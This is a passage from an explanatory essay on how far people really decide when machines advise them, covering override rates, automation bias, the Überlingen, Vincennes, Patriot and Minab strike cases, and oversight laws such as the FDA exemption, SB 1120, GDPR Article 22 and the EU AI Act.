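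### Whether the combination does better

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together, which let them test Scott Morton's case for combining the two.

On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Both can be true. In Leeds, the computer diagnosed 91.8% of patients correctly and the senior doctors 79.6%. If the doctors had used its answers and reached 86%, the computer would have helped them, but it would still have diagnosed more patients correctly on its own.

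Human-AI combinations tended to lose in decision tasks and gain in tasks where people created something, such as a text. They also tended to gain where people were better than the AI to begin with, and to lose where the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it.

These averages come from experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, many of them with members of the public. AI has improved a great deal since then, so it is now likely to outperform people in more tasks, and in such tasks combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone. Such losses are not inevitable. In the 2025 spare parts experiment, the combination beat the algorithm alone because merchants had information about demand that the algorithm lacked. The experiment had no group of merchants working without the algorithm, so it cannot show whether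 the combination also beat them.

### How to read an override rate

The override rate alone is a poor guide to how well people use a machine. Alibaba's packers departed from the algorithm for 5.8% of packages and lost time as a result, while the spare parts merchants changed most of their forecasts and raised profit.

Suppose a program is wrong in a share *a* of cases. Operators override a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. The override rate is then

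*r* = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

An override log gives *r*, but many combinations of *a*, *h* and *f* produce the same *r*. In the invented example below, two ambulance control rooms each override 20 of 1,000 suggestions.

| | Wrong suggestions | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Room B | 100 | 12 | 8 | 88 |

Someone who saw only a 2% override rate could not tell whether a dispatch room had a good program and alert dispatchers, or a worse program and dispatchers who missed most of its mistakes.

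Figliè and colleagues list several signs that researchers use to identify excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate higher than the program's accuracy. Room B shows this sign, since its dispatchers accept 98% of suggestions and only 90% are right. But if they had overridden 100 of every 1,000 suggestions at random, acceptance would match accuracy, and they would still have let through about 90 of the 100 errors. A better check is to compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions, which requires someone to find out which suggestions were wrong.

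Even then, the managers of Room B would not know why dispatchers accept bad suggestions. Dispatchers may have no time to check, fear blame if an override goes badly, or trust the program too much to look, and each reason should leave different evidence.

| Reason for few overrides | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Good advice | Audits find few errors among accepted suggestions |
| Time pressure | Dispatchers catch more errors on quiet shifts |
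| Fear of blame | Dispatchers privately choose another ambulance, then accept the program's |
| Automation bias | Dispatchers miss errors even with time to spare, and seldom open the evidence |

Time pressure does not always reduce overrides, so it is harder to detect than it appears from the table. At Zara, managers of countries with company-owned stores deviated more from the program's recommendations when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they fell back on their old rule of thumb. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to deviate less. A control room should therefore check whether dispatchers catch fewer errors when they are busy, as well as whether they override less.

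To detect fear of blame, a researcher needs to know what operators think before they see the advice. The managers could ask dispatchers to record their own choice first on a small random sample of calls. They could also suspend for a month any requirement to justify overrides. If overrides then rose and most of the additional ones were correct, the requirement had been discouraging dispatchers from acting on good judgement. ONCOCIN's developers removed such a requirement after physicians complained.

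A system's records are even harder to interpret when employers require staff to use it. In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at an advertising company that had used an AI for more than four years to score designs for likely performance. The scores sometimes conflicted with the designers' judgement. A designer who disagrees with a low score can still revise the work until the score rises, and the records will show only that the designer followed the AI.

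Planting errors is the most direct way to test for automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Lack of time is unlikely to explain the difference, because the radiologists were not trying to keep up with a busy clinic.

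Planting errors is too dangerous on live emergency calls, but a control room could do it in a simulator. It could also have experts review a random sample of the suggestions that dispatchers accepted. If the experts checked 300 and found no errors, managers could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of accepted suggestions were wrong.

None of these checks shows what would have happened if the operator had decided differently. The car parts retailer could find out by ignoring its buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores, at the risk of losing some sales. A hospital could do something similar only where doctors considered both treatments acceptable.

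## Accidents in which authority was unclear or nominal

Accident investigators can sometimes work out what would have happened if an operator had decided differently, because cockpit recorders and radar tapes show when each decision was made, to the second. But they investigate only decisions that ended badly. Suppose operators follow a machine's advice 9,900 times and override it 100 times, with five accidents after each choice. Someone who read only the ten accident reports might think the choices equally risky, although overriding was followed by an accident 5% of the time and following the advice about 0.05%. Even those rates could mislead, since operators may override mostly in the hardest cases. Accident reports alone therefore can't show how often an arrangement works, though they can show how it fails.

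### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots approached each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, a computer on board advised them to climb, but they kept descending. The 757's crew was also descending, as its own computer had advised. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

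The computers belonged to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. From successive replies, the computer works out how quickly the distance is shrinking. If two aircraft on a collision course are a distance *r* apart and closing at speed *v*, they will meet after a time

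*t* = *r*/*v*.

When TCAS advised the two crews to act, their aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, so the crews had 36 seconds.

At that altitude, TCAS first warns pilots about 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that they can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still going to pass too close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend", and so that the flight paths don't cross where possible. The 757 was about 50 feet lower, so its crew heard "descend".

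Pilots should respond within five seconds and reach a rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If both crews had done so, the aircraft would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart.

The timings below come from the German federal accident bureau (BFU)'s report on the collision, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The Tupolev's captain was an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, and its copilot had no assigned duties on this flight.

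| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises descent, and the pilot responds within about two seconds | TCAS advises a climb just as the crew starts to descend |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the advice to climb, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
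| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear | |
| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb, and the copilot points this out |

TCAS can reverse its advice if a crew does the opposite, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the 757 descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so the advice never changed. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both the controller and TCAS and stayed level, the 757 would probably have passed several hundred feet below.

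### "An additional instrument"

The crews' documents described TCAS as an aid. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, wrote in its procedures that TCAS information was intended to assist pilots. It added that nothing in the procedures should prevent captains from using their best judgement and full authority to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control.

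The Tu-154M manual ranked keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and described TCAS as "an additional instrument". Another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS advice, but a table listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. The BFU concluded that the manual gave controllers the highest priority. The BFU also listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules, from ICAO's down to the airlines', among the systemic causes of the collision.

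This is the clearest case in which calling a machine an aid may have done harm, because the captain ranked TCAS just as the manual did. But the investigators could not establish why. They suggested three possible reasons, alone or in combination: the captain may have had high expectations of controllers, doubted that TCAS could justify departing from a controller's instruction, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advice.

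The Tupolev's captain had ordered the descent before TCAS advised a climb, and the BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was on the left. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in class but had never practised with it in a simulator, and neither of the two at the controls had experienced a real resolution advisory.

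The 757's crew does not provide a clean comparison, because the two crews differed in much more than the description they had read. The 757's pilots followed TCAS almost at once, but they had practised in a simulator and no controller had told them to do the opposite. Both airlines based their training on the manufacturer's guide, which used the word "backup", and the 757's manuals also left the final decision to the captain.

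The lack of a clear rule for when TCAS advice conflicts with a controller's instruction was probably more dangerous than the word "additional". A crew can treat TCAS as an aid without trouble until the two conflict, and then it has a few seconds to decide which to follow.

TCAS also differs from most decision support because its advice to one crew is paired with its advice to another. A dispatcher can usually reject a suggested ambulance without making the program's other suggestions worse, but when the Tupolev's crew rejected "climb", the 757's correct response to "descend" became dangerous. The BFU accepted in principle that a captain should have the final power of decision, but argued that no pilot in this situation has a better basis for deciding than TCAS.

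In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories regardless of what a controller told them before, during or after the advisory. ICAO has since given advisories that priority, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots. Under the wording the BFU proposed in 2004, pilots could refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and could never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots gave up some discretion so that each crew could count on the other to follow its own advisory.

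The BFU also wanted aircraft to transmit resolution advisories to controllers automatically. Controllers already had to stop directing an aircraft once its crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre. But the Tupolev's crew reported none, and the controller missed the 757's report, so he never knew that his instruction conflicted with the one from TCAS.

### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a successor to NTDS that could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them.

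The inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had believed. Its report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contains both accounts of events.

| | Aegis tapes at launch | Ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
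| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code in a mode that airliners use | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The military code appeared once, on a separate identification set. The sailor using this set had adjusted it to the airfield's distance and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. The set may have picked up a different aircraft, possibly one on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification.

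A petty officer then began calling out over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his console must have shown it climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who joined the inquiry suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject evidence that doesn't fit. The officer coordinating air defence passed the reports to Captain Will Rogers without checking the altitude on his own console. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not show altitude as it changed. He had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

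Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its information alone. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, since the crew trusted one another's reports over the system's accurate data. The Navy had also left the crucial judgement to people. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment".

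Rogers had the formal authority to fire, with the agreement of the admiral commanding the task force, but he depended on subordinates for information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was an uninformed superior, as a captain could be before the Navy had computers. He could have got information directly from Aegis, but he routinely left the consoles to sailors he considered better trained to read them.

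Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not, because an attacker could also have struck from 13,000 feet. The data were correct but easy to miss on the display, and Crowe still wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also recommended more work on making vital information stand out.

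One officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, partly because it was not going to pass close to his ship.

### Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a short published summary of its classified report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

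That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would have no time to check each target. In 30 days of war, however, Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, operators would have seen about four friendly aircraft labelled as missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on their screens would have been friendly.

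The batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of the 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure and calls it unacceptable.

Operators had few ways to tell a false missile from a real one. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers presented their conclusions as icons on a screen. The electronic signals for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises, and a battery often had weak links to other radars that might have settled the question. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing in July 2003 acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied. Bainbridge had warned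 in 1983 that operators would lose skills they did not use.

Even operators with a clear right to refuse would have had little reason to do so, beyond a general doubt about a machine the Army had taught them to trust. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, and said this would require new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarised the board's findings as saying that the machine had too much autonomy. That is fair, but the board also blamed poor identification and communications, and often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

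Giving operators more control also carries risks. Patriot destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and none of the nine caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. A crew that stopped to question each target might have spared the two aircraft but also let a missile through. The crew of *Vincennes* had control over the decision and still shot down the wrong aircraft. If the Army had given Patriot crews a veto but no better evidence, the crews would have been guessing when to use it.

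### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help staff find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

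The most detailed public account of the cause of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, lists too much reliance on AI as one of several reported causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, the recommendation could have come from a fault in the software or from old information that people had put into it, and these two problems call for different remedies.

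*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final call. Neither Amodei nor Petraeus was speaking as a witness.

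Both may well be true, but they concern formal authority. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work evenly around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, which might be enough to notice that a satellite image was years old. Two teams would each have had less than three minutes. Planners may also have examined many of the targets weeks earlier. The public does not know how many people checked the school, when they checked it or what they saw.

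The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Minab resembles *Vincennes*, where people misread good data, or Patriot, where they had little basis for questioning the machine.

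### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe accidents in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system that they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at that person's expense. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

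An accident fits the idea only if the person had little control and still took most of the blame.

| Accident | Control of the people nearest to it | Where official findings put the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Partial: the controller and the Tupolev's captain each made a real choice, with poor information | Both of them, the controller's employer and the rules on TCAS |
| *Vincennes* | Substantial, but with very little time | Mainly Iran, with no one aboard found culpable |
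| Patriot | Little | Identification, communications and the system's design and operation |
| Minab | Unknown | Unpublished |

The controller at Überlingen was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two desks with two radio frequencies and trying to arrange the landing of a delayed airliner. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode that removed the visual conflict warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him 11 times but could not get through.

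The controller still had some control over events. The BFU thought that one person could have handled the three aircraft, and that an instruction about a minute earlier would have kept the two jets properly separated. But it also blamed the managers for the staffing. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* identifies Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, as the most widely criticised party, and reports that it accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers.

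The early news coverage of *Vincennes* also resembled a moral crumple zone. When parts of Fogarty's report leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. But Aegis's data were accurate, and the crew could have read them. Blaming people isn't unfair merely because a computer was involved, although the poor display and the lack of time count in the crew's favour. The military was judging its own people and equipment, and it protected both. The Secretary of Defense eventually withdrew the only censure, a letter to the officer who had passed on the false altitude, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible.

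The Defense Science Board's summary criticises what the Army gave Patriot's operators and how it trained them. Elish's idea would instead predict that the operators took the blame, because they had the least control of the three groups.

However, these inquiries are an imperfect test of whether operators are blamed. German law bars the BFU from assigning blame, and the Pentagon had asked the Defense Science Board for lessons about a weapon. Operators are more likely to be blamed in court or in the press, or to suffer in their careers, and none of these reports covers what happened to the operators afterwards.

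The claim that a human made the final decision at Minab already suggests that an individual was responsible, but the Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the target, what Maven showed them, or whether they had the time and information to reject it.

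## Laws that require a human to decide

Laws in medicine, insurance and lending allow some uses of software only if a human makes the decision. People can easily claim that a human made the final decision, as they did after the Minab strike, but outsiders have difficulty checking. Regulators and judges therefore have to settle what counts as proof that a person really decides.

### The American exemption for decision support

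In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four criteria that a program must meet:

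1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

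Under the FDA's interpretation, the program may inform or influence a decision but must not be intended to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. Keen and Scott Morton defined decision support in similar words in 1978. The requirement for independent review adds to their definition by giving the professional the means to disagree.

The FDA recommends that developers help professionals review a program's reasoning by explaining in plain language how they built and tested it, identifying the data it uses and pointing out anything missing from the patient's record. A program for urgent decisions fails the review requirement because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

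Two of the FDA's example programs are alike in almost everything except what the doctor can review. Both search a database of clinical studies and give the doctor a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. Neither is for urgent use.

| Criterion | Cancer program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Met |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
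| Supports a professional | Met | Met |
| Basis open to review | Met: shows the full studies, those closest to the patient's case, and drug warnings | Not met: omits all of these |

The cancer program is therefore exempt, while the depression program is a device. The depression program's developer could probably get the exemption by adding the missing information, without changing any recommendations. This gives developers a good reason to show their evidence. But the FDA's examples assume that doctors have enough time to assess the studies. If a clinic allowed ten minutes per patient and its doctors never opened the studies, the cancer program would presumably still be exempt.

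The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size, and that its commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute.

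Under the new guidance, a program that gives only one recommendation still counts as a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other requirements. The agency does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. MYCIN gave similar advice in the 1970s, but its meningitis cases would probably have been too urgent to qualify. The FDA now tolerates some programs that suggest a single option (level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), as well as those that offer a short list (level 3). A doctor who sees only one option has less to compare, so the explanation of its basis matters more.

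### Why vendors prefer "support"

A vendor whose product qualifies for the exemption avoids the cost and delay of FDA review. According to an article in the National Law Review, software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, "offers options rather than commands" and makes its reasoning clear enough to evaluate. Describing a product as support may also make it easier to sell, since the physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed preferred programs that assisted them to ones that took over their work. If a patient is harmed, the vendor can point out that the doctor made the decision. These advantages don't depend on how often doctors check the recommendations.

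However, the description alone does not secure the exemption. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that drafts a radiology report from the radiologist's own written findings. If the program also analyses the scan to produce the findings, it remains a device that the FDA intends to regulate. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals is also a device.

Physicians have adopted the language of assistance too. In June 2018 the American Medical Association (AMA) passed its first policy on artificial intelligence, which it calls "augmented intelligence". According to a report to the association's trustees, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*, the term was more appropriate in healthcare because it reflected "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making"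 when people work with these systems. AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* explains that the term emphasises AI's assistive role and a design that enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it.

The AMA uses the term to express what it wants from AI, but the term could describe either a program that helps a physician think or one whose output a physician merely signs. The policies the AMA adopted in June 2026 are easier to check. They call for regular audits of the AI tools insurers use to review care, and oppose substituting AI for a physician's review. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said insurers must be open about whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision.

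### Insurance decisions in California

*California SB 1120* (2024) restricts software that helps health insurers judge whether care is medically necessary. The software must not "supplant" health care providers' decision-making, and it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the circumstances of the case.

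The law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls the law "both prescriptive and vague". For instance, it does not make clear whether software may approve care by itself. Its ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that software may approve care alone, but the next sentence reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians. Allowing automatic approvals would make sense if wrongly refusing care usually does more harm than wrongly approving it.

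SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A law that required only a doctor's signature would permit such reviews. SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, so records of review times could be strong evidence that an insurer had broken the law.

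State regulators can inspect the software, and Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that wilful violations may bring significant penalties. When an insurer refuses care, it must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a doctor can argue the patient's case with a person. Naming the professional also makes them easy to blame, even if the insurer left them no time for a proper review.

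### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

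The word "solely" seems to allow a way round the rule, in which a computer produces a score and someone else makes the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

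The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling did not ban credit scores, since one of the exceptions might apply.

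In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, and the court looked at who had real authority. The court did not specify how to measure whether a lender draws strongly on a score, and agreement between the lender's decisions and the scores is not enough to show it. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of the 200 applicants whose scores fall below its cut-off. If loan officers who had never seen the scores would have refused 190 of the same people, the scores made little difference. A better test compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be alike in most other ways. If the bank lends to 90% of those just above it and 5% of those just below, the score is probably deciding the outcome.

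Verfassungsblog points out the awkward consequence that the same score may be a decision at one bank and only one factor among several at another. A credit agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, but it may not know at that point how its customers will use the score.

The case also concerned a score that one company sold to another. The court did not decide how much an employee must contribute when a company uses its own program, which is more common among operators of decision support.

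### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains more detailed rules for the people who supervise a machine. They cover "high-risk" systems, a category that includes programs for dispatching ambulances. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

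- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Automation bias may be difficult to prevent through awareness alone. If an ambulance leaves automatically after ten seconds, a dispatcher trained to recognise the bias still has only those ten seconds to object. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They also argue that focusing on providers does not adequately address causes in a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example,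 a provider can build a clear screen, but the ambulance service decides how many dispatchers are on duty.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, but the figure could be close to 20% if the same misleading photographs fool both checkers. The second check therefore helps most when the checkers use different evidence and don't know each other's answer.

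Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to take effect for many of them on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as ambulance dispatch programs, as 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

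### What each law accepts as evidence

The four laws call for different evidence that a person has real authority, and each leaves something important unmeasured.

| Law | Evidence that matters | What may go unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Cures Act exemption | The program's design and labelling let a professional review its reasoning | Whether professionals do so |
| SB 1120 | A licensed clinician considered the patient's own case and is named in any refusal sent to the provider | How long the clinician spent |
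| GDPR Article 22 | How strongly the final decision depends on the automated output | Whether human involvement improves the decision |
| AI Act Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | How many errors they catch |

Regulators could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report how many planted errors their staff catch under a normal workload. The FDA comes closest, noting that some developers may need to test whether users can review a recommendation as intended.

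### Green's criticism and a reply

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He cites evidence that people generally cannot oversee algorithms as these policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, as radiologists and retail buyers also did in experiments. He argues that a rule relying on such oversight therefore offers little protection, but makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

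If Green is right, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none, because without a promise of human review an agency might have had to defend the algorithm's accuracy or decide not to use it. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The FAA extended SMART nationwide while lawmakers were still asking for a safety evaluation. Under Green's proposal, it would have had to make its case first. The proposed process would be slow, and agencies may find it hard to test oversight realistically before a system is in use.

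Defenders of human oversight rules can reply that the rules have purposes besides catching errors as they happen. The rules can also give people a right of appeal, identify who is responsible and ensure that someone has the power to stop the system. SB 1120 requires insurers to tell patients how to file a grievance, and Article 22 lets people contest many automated decisions. Someone who appeals may know a decisive fact that neither the program nor its operator had, such as that they paid off a debt years ago.

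Appeals also help reviewers find errors. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks refusals at random will find that about 10% are wrong. But if 60 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 40 of the other 900, then 60% of the appeals concern wrong refusals. Even a reviewer who reversed every appealed refusal would correct 60 decisions and make only 40 wrong. The 40 wrongly refused applicants who did not appeal would still get nothing.

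The power to stop a system is useful when it keeps making the same kind of mistake, because a manager can act on the pattern without having caught each error at the time. But stopping the system is practical only if there is another way to do the work.

This reply is strongest for loans and insurance, where a company can often reverse a wrong decision and compensate the person affected. It is much weaker when an ambulance arrives too late or a missile is already in flight. An appeal can then establish responsibility but cannot undo the harm, so there is a stronger case for Green's demand for evidence before the system is used.
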